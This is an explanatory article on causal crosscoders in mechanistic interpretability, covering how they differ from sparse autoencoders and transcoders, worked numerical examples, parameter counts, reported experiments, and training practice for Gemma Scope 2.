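# Causal crosscoders: finding features shared across the layers of a neural network

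## What crosscoders are and why one layer is not enough

A crosscoder is a tool for studying the inside of a neural network. It takes a model's internal activations at several layers and rebuilds them all from one short list of learned units, so a single unit can represent the same content at every layer where it appears. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they called a preliminary note and asked readers to treat like results shown at a lab meeting. Causal crosscoders are variants that follow the order in which the model computes, with each unit reading one layer and rebuilding only that layer or later ones.

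Crosscoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The motivation for a dictionary that covers several layers comes from how a transformer passes information from one layer to the next.

### Layers and the residual stream

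A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then updates the vector at each token position in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer of neurons, transforms the vector at each position on its own. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out the normalisation steps, the update is

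$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Both steps add to the vector, so the vector after layer $\ell$ is the original token vector plus the outputs of every attention module and MLP so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that each layer reads from with one linear map and writes to with another. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

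The model also has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions to carry their outputs. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain 100 neurons for each dimension of the stream, and the later layers contain about as many.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually describe the content of the residual stream in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding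 the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

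Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a readout along one feature's direction also picks up about 31 percent of its neighbour's value. This rarely matters if features seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of the remaining interference. Whether large language models also use superposition is less settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis, and points out that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even where features do not outnumber neurons.

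If superposition holds, the coordinates of an activation vector do not show its features, and the feature directions are unknown. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition is useful only when features are sparse, so one can look for a set of directions from which each activation vector can be rebuilt using only a few at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) carries out this search at one layer. For an activation vector $a$ it computes

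$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The vector $f$ has one entry for each latent, the learned unit of the dictionary, and there are usually many times more latents than dimensions in $a$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent has a row of encoder weights, which determines how strongly it activates, and a column of decoder weights, which is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt vector $\hat{a}$. Training minimises

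$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total activation, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. Without the penalty, a dictionary this wide could copy its input perfectly without isolating any features. The decoder columns also need a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer and, by Anthropic's count, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

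A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate is sometimes poor. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents.

An SAE also describes only what is present at one point in the model, not how an MLP computed it. That computation is hard to trace because a typical SAE direction mixes a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the transcoder for this purpose. It has the same equations as an SAE but a different target, since it must predict an MLP's output $\text{MLP}(x)$ from its input $x$. The encoder vector of a transcoder latent therefore lies in the MLP's input space, and the decoder vector lies in its output space. Some questions can then be answered from the weights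 alone. For one latent in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which tokens in the vocabulary would activate it most directly and got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects surnames, mostly Polish ones. In a blind comparison on the language model Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, so the change of target does not seem to make latents harder to interpret.

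### A feature that two layers build together

SAEs and transcoders both work on one layer at a time, and there are two separate reasons to think that this is the wrong unit. One concerns how a feature comes into being. Collapse each layer into a single function, $F_1$ and $F_2$. After two layers the residual stream holds

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0)\big).$$

The second layer receives both the first layer's input and its output. When $F_2$ responds mainly to the $h_0$ part of its input, the last term is close to $F_2(h_0)$, so both layers are in effect processing $h_0$. Lindsey and colleagues call them "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection from the earlier to the later. A computation that needs only one step could then be split across both layers. They think this might be quite natural in a model that has more layers than the computation has steps.

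Superposition within a layer spreads a feature over many neurons, each of which also serves other features. Cross-layer superposition spreads it over neurons in several layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 fires on legal text and Latin quotations, and a neuron in layer 2 fires on legal text and tax tables. Identifying legal text then requires the activations of both neurons, and a dictionary trained on the output of either layer alone has only one of them. The residual stream after layer 2 contains the sum of both layers' contributions, but a dictionary trained on that sum cannot separate them by layer.

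This is an argument that models could work this way, but it doesn't show that they do. A feature that grows stronger over several layers is consistent with this, but as Lindsey and colleagues say, it is equally consistent with one layer producing the feature and the next amplifying it.

### A feature that stays in the stream

The other reason for a joint dictionary is that features persist across layers. A direction that one layer writes into the residual stream remains in the sum at every later layer until something cancels it, so training a separate SAE at each layer means learning the same feature repeatedly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rightly distinguish this persistence from joint formation, because a feature can persist for twenty layers after a single layer has built it.

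There is direct evidence of such duplicates. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched latents between SAEs at layers 5 and 6 and compared the automatically written descriptions of each pair. The descriptions' average similarity in meaning was 0.682 for the pairs with the most persistent directions and 0.157 for the least persistent pairs. The most persistent pairs were overwhelmingly latents for a single name, such as "Cruz", "Matt" or "Scott". These are about the simplest features a model could have, so the result is weak evidence of how abstract features behave across more layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a broader finding that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers.

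The duplicates do most harm when someone tries to draw a causal graph of a computation. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are present by layer L. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, say with a logical "and", into feature 3. All three features are still present at layer L+4. An SAE at each layer finds whatever is there:

| Feature | L | L+1 | L+2 | L+3 | L+4 | Latents in per-layer SAEs | Latents in an ideal crosscoder |
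|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | | | | | 13 | 3 |

Most arrows in the graph of the 13 latents show only that a feature at one layer causes itself at the next. Based on the table, there would be ten of these (four each for features 1 and 2, and two for feature 3), plus two arrows for each of the two stages that compute feature 3. The crosscoder's graph needs only two arrows, one from feature 1 to feature 3 and one from feature 2 to feature 3.

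Going from 13 to 3 loses some information. In the example, the model computes feature 3 in two stages, but the short graph shows only one. Lindsey and colleagues warn more generally that a crosscoder's causal description probably differs from that of the underlying model.

One could also try to remove the duplicates after training, by matching the latents of separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice because of the randomness in SAE training. If two dictionaries for the same layer can differ in half their latents, a latent with no match at the next layer may reflect either a change in the model or an accident of training. A crosscoder does the matching during training.

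### The basic crosscoder

Let $a^{\ell}(x)$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for an input $x$. The crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix for each layer in the chosen set. It adds up what they produce and applies ReLU once:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{enc}\, a^{\ell}(x) + b_{enc}\Big).$$

The result is one vector of latent activations that all the layers share. A separate decoder for each layer then rebuilds that layer from the shared vector:

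$$\hat{a}^{\ell}(x) = W^{\ell}_{dec}\, f(x) + b^{\ell}_{dec}.$$

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty that grows with each latent's activation and with the lengths of its decoder vectors. With a single layer, the equations are those of an SAE. With several, a crosscoder is close to an SAE trained on the layers' activation vectors joined end to end. An answer under *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* explains a crosscoder that covers two models in the same way. Some later versions make the shared vector sparse by a different method. *fmxcoders* (2026), for example, keeps the same architecture but replaces ReLU with a general sparsifying step, such as one that keeps only the largest activations.

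A case with two layers, two dimensions per layer and two latents, A and B, is small enough to work by hand. Let all the biases be zero, and let the weights be

$$W^1_{enc} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^2_{enc} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^1_{dec} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^2_{dec} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

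The decoder columns show what each latent represents at each layer. Latent A points along (1, 0) at layer 1 and along (0, 1) at layer 2, so its direction turns by 90 degrees between the layers. Latent B contributes nothing at layer 1 and points along (1, 0) at layer 2.

For an input with $a^1 = (2, 0)$ and $a^2 = (1, 2)$, the layer-1 encoder gives (1, 0) and the layer-2 encoder gives (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged because both entries are positive. So A has activation 2 and B has activation 1. The layer-1 decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0) = (2, 0), and the layer-2 decoder returns 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 2). The crosscoder reconstructs both layers exactly with two active latents. Separate SAEs would have needed three: one for A at layer 1, one for A at layer 2, and one for B.

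Sharing one activation across layers can cause reconstruction errors. Suppose a second input has $a^1 = (1, 0)$ and $a^2 = (0, 3)$, so that A's content is weak at layer 1 and strong at layer 2. The encoders give (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), and A's activation is again 2. The decoders return (2, 0) and (0, 2), each wrong by 1, for a total squared error of 2. No other single value for A would do better. A latent has one activation per input, and its decoder vectors fix the ratio of its strengths at different layers to be the same for every input. If that ratio varies between inputs in the model, the crosscoder will either have some error or need more latents to represent the difference.

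### What counts as the same feature

In the worked example, latent A is one feature, even though its directions in the two layers are unrelated, because both layers use the same activation. For a crosscoder, "the same feature" therefore means one that is active on the same inputs, and its direction can change from layer to layer.

In earlier work, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted one dictionary to the pooled activation vectors from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. It modelled each vector $x$ as a sparse non-negative combination of the dictionary's columns plus a small remainder $\epsilon$, so that $x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon$, where $\Phi$ is the dictionary and $\alpha$ holds the weights. Each dictionary element therefore has the same direction in every layer, and only its weight changes with depth.

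This was enough to follow some features as they formed. At the input layer, one element responded to the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 2, most of the examples that activated it most strongly used "left" to mean "departed", and by layer 4 all of them did. Yun and colleagues then used only the element's layer-4 activation to predict whether "left" was a verb in a given sentence. This reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 percent, slightly above the 96.3 percent of a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. They also found that an element's strength rose and fell smoothly across the layers, as expected if features persist in the residual stream.

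A fixed direction is a problem when a feature's direction changes between layers. For the first input of the worked case, a dictionary of this kind with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the first column weight 2 at layer 1. At layer 2, it gives the first column weight 1 and the second weight 2. The first column represents A at layer 1 and B at layer 2, but the dictionary treats it as one feature. A also moves from the first column to the second.

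Something similar may explain a puzzling result from a modern version of the approach. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer, mainly in Pythia models. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Instead, a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer differed from token to token. The spread over layers was about a hundred times larger across tokens than within a single token. If a feature's direction changes between layers, different latents would represent it at different layers, which would produce this pattern. But the pattern stayed much the same when they corrected for changes of coordinates with a ready-made linear map for each layer, so a rotation common to all features is an unlikely cause. Each feature could still rotate differently,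 and Lindsey and colleagues did find that most crosscoder latents change direction substantially from layer to layer.

Matching by activity can also merge features that are different. Suppose layer 3 represents the word "Paris", layer 10 represents "the capital of France", and the two are active on nearly the same inputs in the training text. The crosscoder's training then strongly favors merging them into one latent, even though the model computed the second from the first. Matching by a fixed direction would be more likely to keep them separate.

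Matching by activity does not require the layers to share a coordinate system, or even to belong to the same network. If the activation vectors $a^{\ell}$ come from two models that process the same text, a latent with sizeable decoder vectors in both represents something the models have in common. Researchers use this for model diffing, the search for internal differences between two related models.

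The basic equations ignore the order in which a single model computes its layers. In the worked case, half of A's activation came from layer 2, and that activation then helped to rebuild layer 1, which the model computes before layer 2. Lindsey and colleagues call this form of crosscoder acausal. The causal variants restrict which layers a latent can read from and rebuild.

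## Choosing which layers a feature reads from and writes to

The word "causal" in "causal crosscoder" refers only to the order of the layers, not to whether a latent affects the model's behaviour. To establish such an effect, researchers have to change the latent's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as they would with an SAE.

### Which layers each variant uses

For a model with four layers, the table shows what a single latent reads and rebuilds in each kind of dictionary. The latent belongs to layer 2 in every row except the acausal one, where it has no layer of its own.

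| Dictionary | The latent reads | The latent rebuilds or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | residual stream at layer 2 | residual stream at layer 2 |
| Acausal crosscoder | residual stream at layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | residual stream at layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | residual stream at layer 2 | residual stream at layers 2, 3 and 4 |
| Cross-layer transcoder (strictly causal) | residual stream just before MLP 2 | outputs of MLPs 2, 3 and 4 |

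For the weakly causal crosscoder, let $f^{i}$ hold the activations of the latents that read layer $i$. The equations are then

$$f^{i} = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{i}_{enc}\,a^{i} + b^{i}_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell} = \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} W^{i\to\ell}_{dec}\, f^{i} + b^{\ell}_{dec}.$$

The acausal crosscoder's encoder sums contributions from all layers. Here the decoder does the summing instead, and it includes only latents from the layer being rebuilt and earlier layers. For example, it rebuilds layer 3 from the latents of layers 1, 2 and 3. Each allowed pair of layers has its own decoder matrix, so a four-layer model has 10 decoder matrices, out of 16 possible pairs.

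A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has equations of the same form but a different target. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) defines it with the residual stream before each MLP as the input and the MLP outputs as the target. The paper also replaces ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. A latent at layer 2 that helps predict the output of MLP 2 still counts as strictly causal, because the model computes that output after the vector that the latent reads.

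Changing the target has the same effect as moving from SAEs to transcoders. A weakly causal latent is trained to reconstruct the same vector it reads, so it can reduce the error just by recording content that is already there, whereas a CLT latent has to predict what the MLPs will add.

Papers differ in how they use "causal". *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which uses crosscoders to work towards mathematical proofs about a model's performance, calls a crosscoder causal if it predicts later layers from earlier ones and acausal if it predicts the same layers it reads. A weakly causal crosscoder does some of each, so it fits neither definition well. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines causal crosscoders as those that read only from layers up to and including layer $\ell$. On the most natural reading, this would let one latent read layers 1, 2 and 3 together and rebuild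 layers 3 and 4. The weakly causal design that Lindsey and colleagues tested is narrower, because each latent reads exactly one layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, follows the narrower definition.

### What the restriction adds

McDougall and colleagues' basic reason for weak causality is that it stops latents from using information in later layers to encode earlier activations. Suppose a model determines only at layer 8 that the word "bank" means the side of a river. An acausal latent can detect this meaning at layer 8. The stream at layer 2 contains little more than the word "bank", but the latent can still help reconstruct it because that word is present whenever the latent is active. Someone who sees the latent's sizeable decoder vector at layer 2 might wrongly conclude that the model has already determined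 the meaning there. A weakly causal latent for the river meaning has to read from a layer where that meaning is present, and it can't write to any earlier layer.

The earlier example with two layers and latents A and B becomes weakly causal if A reads only layer 1 and B reads only layer 2, each with an encoder weight of 1, and the decoders stay the same. For the first input, $a^1 = (2, 0)$ and $a^2 = (1, 2)$, the activations are again 2 and 1, and the reconstruction is still exact. For the second, $a^1 = (1, 0)$ and $a^2 = (0, 3)$, A now has activation 1 instead of 2. Layer 1 is reconstructed exactly, but the reconstruction of layer 2 is (0, 1) instead of (0, 3), for a squared error of 4. The acausal version had a squared error of 2, because it overstated A at layer 1 and understated it at layer 2. In the causal version, layer 2 has no influence on the description of layer 1, but the fit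 to layer 2 is worse. To correct that, the dictionary would need another latent that reads layer 2.

The restriction also gives every latent a layer of origin. The closest equivalent for an acausal latent is the layer where its decoder vector is longest. The origin is a property of the dictionary and only indirect evidence about the model. If a dictionary has few latents at layer 3, a latent that reads layer 5 may end up representing a feature from layer 3. Its origin shows that its content is readable at layer 5, but the model may have computed that content earlier.

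### Crediting an effect to its layer of origin

Latents with a layer of origin can shorten a causal explanation. Lindsey and colleagues describe a latent $i$ that reads layer 10 and a latent $j$ that reads layer 1 and writes to every later layer. Before the nonlinearity, the activation of $i$ is the dot product of its encoder vector $e_i$ with the residual stream at layer 10, plus a bias. If one substitutes the crosscoder's reconstruction for the stream, the part of this that comes from $j$ is

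$$f_j \,\big(e_i \cdot d_j^{\,1\to 10}\big),$$

where $d_j^{\,1\to 10}$ is the decoder vector with which $j$ helps to rebuild layer 10. With an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.4, latent $j$ contributes 1.2. The explanation can then "hop back" from layer 10 to layer 1 in a single step. With a separate SAE at each layer, the same credit would pass through nine steps, from a latent at layer 10 to one at layer 9 and so on down.

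In the weakly causal case, latents that read layer 10, including $i$, also help to rebuild layer 10. The calculation therefore credits some of $i$'s activation to $i$ itself or to other latents that read layer 10, which doesn't explain where the content came from. A CLT avoids this because a latent that reads the stream before MLP 10 can receive input only from the outputs of MLPs 1 to 9, from attention and from the original token vector. The credit $j$ gets along the residual stream is then the sum of the contributions from its decoder vectors for those nine MLPs.

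A short path may also skip steps the model took. In the earlier example, a model computes "the capital of France" by layer 10 from "Paris" at layer 3. A weakly causal latent for "Paris" reads layer 3, but its decoder vector at layer 10 can include the direction for "the capital of France". A later latent that depends on "the capital of France" would then be attributed directly to "Paris", and the path would omit the step where the model looked up the fact. Respecting the order of layers doesn't prevent this. Lindsey and colleagues found both weakly and strictly causal crosscoders helpful for simplifying graphs of how features interact, but left open how faithful the simplified graphs are.

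### Why strictly causal latents miss attention

A crosscoder works on one token position at a time. If an attention module at layer 5 copies a name from the start of the sentence to the current word, the name was not in the current word's residual stream before layer 5. A latent that reads that position at layer 2, or even just before the attention module, therefore can't predict the name. An MLP's output is easier to predict because the MLP uses only the vector at its own position.

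Weakly causal latents partly avoid the problem. A latent that reads the residual stream after layer 5 can detect the name once attention has copied it there, but it can't show where the name came from or why the model retrieved it.

Lindsey and colleagues listed three possible remedies for the strict case. The first is to use strictly causal latents for the MLPs and treat attention as linear by fixing the attention pattern to the one the model produced on the prompt. The second is to pair strictly causal latents for MLP outputs with weakly causal latents for attention outputs. The third is to build an interpretable replacement for the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues used the first. With the pattern fixed, the information that attention moves between positions is a linear function of the residual stream, so one can trace it back to particular latents. Their method shows what information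 moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to the tokens it did.

### Counting the weights

The choice of variant greatly affects the number of parameters in a crosscoder. An example is a crosscoder with 10,000 latents on 4 layers of width 1,000, ignoring the biases.

In the acausal version, every latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each of the 4 layers. That makes 4 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 40 million encoder weights and as many decoder weights, or 80 million in total. Four SAEs with 10,000 latents each have the same number of weights, which matches the general rule in *fmxcoders* that a crosscoder has as many weights as a set of SAEs of the same size, one for each layer.

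The weakly causal version has 2,500 latents at each of the four layers, or 10,000 in total. Each latent has one encoder vector of 1,000 weights, so the encoders need 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million weights. Latents at layer 1 write to four layers, those at layer 2 to three, those at layer 3 to two, and those at layer 4 to one. The decoders need 2,500 × 1,000 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 25 million weights, which brings the total to 35 million.

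More generally, with $L$ layers, width $d$ and $n$ latents at each layer, a weakly causal crosscoder has

$$dnL + dn\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2} = \frac{dn}{2}\big(L^2 + 3L\big)$$

weights. The first term counts the encoders and the second the decoders. A CLT has the same count, and Barez and colleagues give this formula for it with $n = ed$, where $e$ is the number of latents per dimension of the stream.

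The number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers because each added layer brings $n$ new latents and also gives every latent from earlier layers one more layer to write to. If the total number of latents stayed fixed, the number of weights would grow only in proportion to the number of layers. In the next table, the width stays at 1,000 and the number of latents at 2,500 per layer, and the acausal crosscoder has the same total number of latents as the others.

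| Layers | Per-layer SAEs or transcoders | Weakly causal crosscoder or CLT | Acausal crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 million | 35 million | 80 million |
| 8 | 40 million | 110 million | 320 million |
| 16 | 80 million | 380 million | 1,280 million |

So the acausal crosscoder's size also grows with the square of the model's depth, and for deep models it approaches four times the size of a causal crosscoder with the same number of latents. Per-layer dictionaries grow only linearly. Most of a causal crosscoder's weights are in its decoders: 340 million of the 380 million at 16 layers.

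These counts don't show which dictionary makes better use of a given amount of compute, since a dictionary with larger latents may need fewer of them to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders trained with the same amount of compute, and found the CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others. Each CLT latent took more compute to train, but the CLTs needed few enough latents in total to make up for it.

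Leaving layers out also reduces the computation needed. McDougall and colleagues released weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but each covers only four layers, at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the model's depth. They trained CLTs on all layers only for the two smallest models. When the layers are this far apart, a latent's layer of origin shows only roughly where the model computed the feature. For example, a latent that reads the layer at 50 percent depth may represent something the model computed anywhere between 25 and 50 percent depth.

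### The 18-layer experiment

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. They rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally, and used the same sparsity coefficient for both methods. For each of several compute budgets, they searched for the best combination of dictionary size and training length.

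Training an acausal crosscoder with 1,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 1,000 latents each, which have 18,000 latents in total. For the crosscoder to be as compute-efficient as the SAEs, each of its latents must therefore replace many SAE latents.

Lindsey and colleagues first compared the crosscoder with the SAEs by measuring the training loss on new text. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder's loss was much lower than the SAEs'. They take this as a sign that the layers share a good deal of linearly correlated content. But at large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

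*Crosscoder*, an informal set of reading notes on the experiment, estimates that the crosscoder needed about an eighth as many latents as the SAEs. This is a rough figure from a weak source, but it fits the compute result. If a crosscoder latent takes 18 times as much compute as an SAE latent and replaces eight of them, the crosscoder should need about 2.3 times as much compute (18 / 8).

The training loss is a demanding test for a crosscoder because it penalizes a latent for its decoder vector at every layer. A latent that writes to all 18 layers is penalized 18 times, much as 18 SAE latents would be. The loss therefore measures how few latents it takes to describe any one layer. Someone who wants to describe the whole model would count each latent once, however many layers it covers. So Lindsey and colleagues also compared reconstruction error with L0, the average number of latents active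 on a token, which they summed over all 18 dictionaries for the SAEs. By this count, the crosscoder did dramatically better.

According to the same reading notes, L0 fell by a factor of 15 to 40. With 18 layers, merging perfect duplicates could reduce the count by a factor of at most 18, so the upper end of this range must have another cause or be a misreading. Part of the reduction also comes from the counting method, because a crosscoder latent counts as one unit even if its content changes between layers. The experiment did not systematically test whether fewer units are easier to understand. Lindsey and colleagues say only that, anecdotally, crosscoder latents seemed about as interpretable as SAE latents.

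### The causal and windowed versions

Lindsey and colleagues also trained weakly causal crosscoders. For the same compute, their loss was slightly worse than that of per-layer SAEs and slightly better than that of the acausal crosscoder. They needed 3 to 4 times as many latents as the acausal crosscoder to reach the same loss.

Both results can hold because a weakly causal latent has fewer vectors than an acausal one. In an 18-layer model, an acausal latent has 36 vectors, 18 for the encoder and 18 for the decoder. A weakly causal latent has one encoder vector and, if latents are spread evenly over the layers, an average of 9.5 decoder vectors. The total of 10.5 is 29 percent of the acausal count. With 3 to 4 times as many latents, the causal dictionary has 0.9 to 1.2 times as many weights as the acausal one, so the two should need similar compute.

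Lindsey and colleagues do not explain why causal latents fall behind. One likely reason is that a causal latent reads from only one layer, while an acausal latent can combine evidence from 18. A feature that the model computes at different depths in different contexts would also need several causal latents. The comparison with SAEs may understate the causal version's efficiency, because it used a simple implementation that computes with every latent, active or not. Sparse kernels skip the inactive latents and save the most computation in the decoder, which holds about 90 percent of the causal version's weights. Lindsey and colleagues thought these kernels might let it use less compute than per-layer SAEs.

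Another way to save compute is to give each latent a window of $K$ neighbouring layers, which it can both read and rebuild. With $K = 1$ this is a set of per-layer SAEs, and with $K = 18$ it is the full acausal crosscoder. In experiments, the loss changed fairly linearly as the window grew, with no obvious best size. This suggests that features vary widely in how many layers they cover. If most covered only, say, five layers, a window of that size should have captured nearly all of the benefit with a fraction of the compute. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that took the same compute, so there is little reason to use windows in general.

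These comparisons all come from preliminary work on a single model and rely mainly on the loss. They are good evidence of how much compute each variant needs, but weak evidence of which variant describes a model most accurately.

### Before and after a single MLP

Lindsey and colleagues also applied the weakly causal pattern to a single MLP. They trained a crosscoder on two sites, the residual stream before the MLP and the output that the MLP adds to the stream. The latents read only the first site and rebuild both. A transcoder rebuilds only the MLP's output, so it can't directly show whether a latent's content was already in the stream.

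For each latent one can compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors, for example with

$$r = \frac{\|d^{\,post}\|}{\|d^{\,pre}\| + \|d^{\,post}\|}.$$

A value near 0 means that the latent matters only for the stream before the MLP, and a value near 1 means that it matters only for the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present at both sites, and those present only in the output. Latents in the last group are candidates for features that this MLP computes. The training penalty may partly cause this grouping, because it applies to each decoder vector separately and so tends to shrink the less useful one to zero.

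Every encoder vector is in the space before the MLP, so one can also calculate how much each older latent contributes to a new one. The contribution is the older latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector in that space with the new latent's encoder vector. In one case, the new latent responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its inputs were latents that each responded to one such word in certain contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw latents for specific instances contribute to a latent for a more abstract concept, but they describe this observation as anecdotal. For latents present at both sites, the two decoder directions were only weakly related, which may help explain why directions drift across layers.

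### Which variant suits which purpose

An acausal crosscoder suits an inventory of what a model represents, where the aim is to cover many layers with as few latents as possible and the order of computation doesn't matter. It is also the right choice when an argument requires the same latents at every layer, as does the proof proposed in *Interactions between crosscoder features*. That proof applies the model's next layer to the crosscoder's reconstruction of one layer, then measures how far the result is from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer. This works only if one set of latent activations describes both layers, so the researchers used an acausal crosscoder, trained at 17 points in a small story-writing model.

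A weakly causal crosscoder is well suited to studying how a model represents something and at which depth the representation first appears. It can pick up information that attention has brought in, and each latent reads from a single layer, so the latents can be computed without running the rest of the model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used one with 10 million latents to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text.

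A CLT is the better tool for finding which computations produced a particular output, because its latents stand in for the MLPs' computation and are never counted as causes of themselves. However, attention still needs some separate treatment, and a CLT for a deep model needs many weights. Ameisen and colleagues favour CLTs but say that per-layer transcoders can still give useful results for groups that find them easier or cheaper to train. To study only what one MLP adds, one can use the crosscoder on its two sides, which needs only three vectors per latent.

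## Training a causal crosscoder

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, is a useful example because it includes trained crosscoders and an account of how McDougall and colleagues made them. Each crosscoder covers four layers. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, for example, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. The crosscoders have 64,000, 256,000, 512,000 or 1 million latents and a target L0 of 50 or 150. The technical paper leaves some steps unspecified and is inconsistent about others, but experiments on related dictionaries fill some of the gaps.

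### Collecting and scaling the activations

Training starts with running the base model over text and recording the residual stream vector at each of the four layers for every token. The four vectors from a token have to stay together, because a latent that reads one of them must also help rebuild the later ones. McDougall and colleagues drew their text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. For the chat versions of the models, they took users' prompts from public datasets, generated replies with the matching Gemma model, and continued training the existing dictionaries on these conversations.

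Tokens from one document tend to have related activations, so each batch should mix tokens from many documents. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Layer TopK* when training CLTs on all 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B-Base. They took up to 512 random tokens from each sequence, kept about 164,000 tokens in a buffer, and drew each batch from it at random. They also discarded any token whose activation at any layer was more than 20 times as long as the batch average, because such outliers would destabilise training. Almost all the discarded tokens were the first in their sequence.

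The layers' activations also need a common scale. Suppose the average squared length of the activation vectors is 100 at one layer and 10,000 at another, and the crosscoder fails to reconstruct 20 percent of it at both. The squared errors are then 20 and 2,000, so training would almost entirely reduce the error at the second layer. McDougall and colleagues divide each layer's vectors by a fixed number that makes their mean squared length 1, so both errors become 0.2. After training, they fold these numbers into the weights so that users can feed in raw activations.

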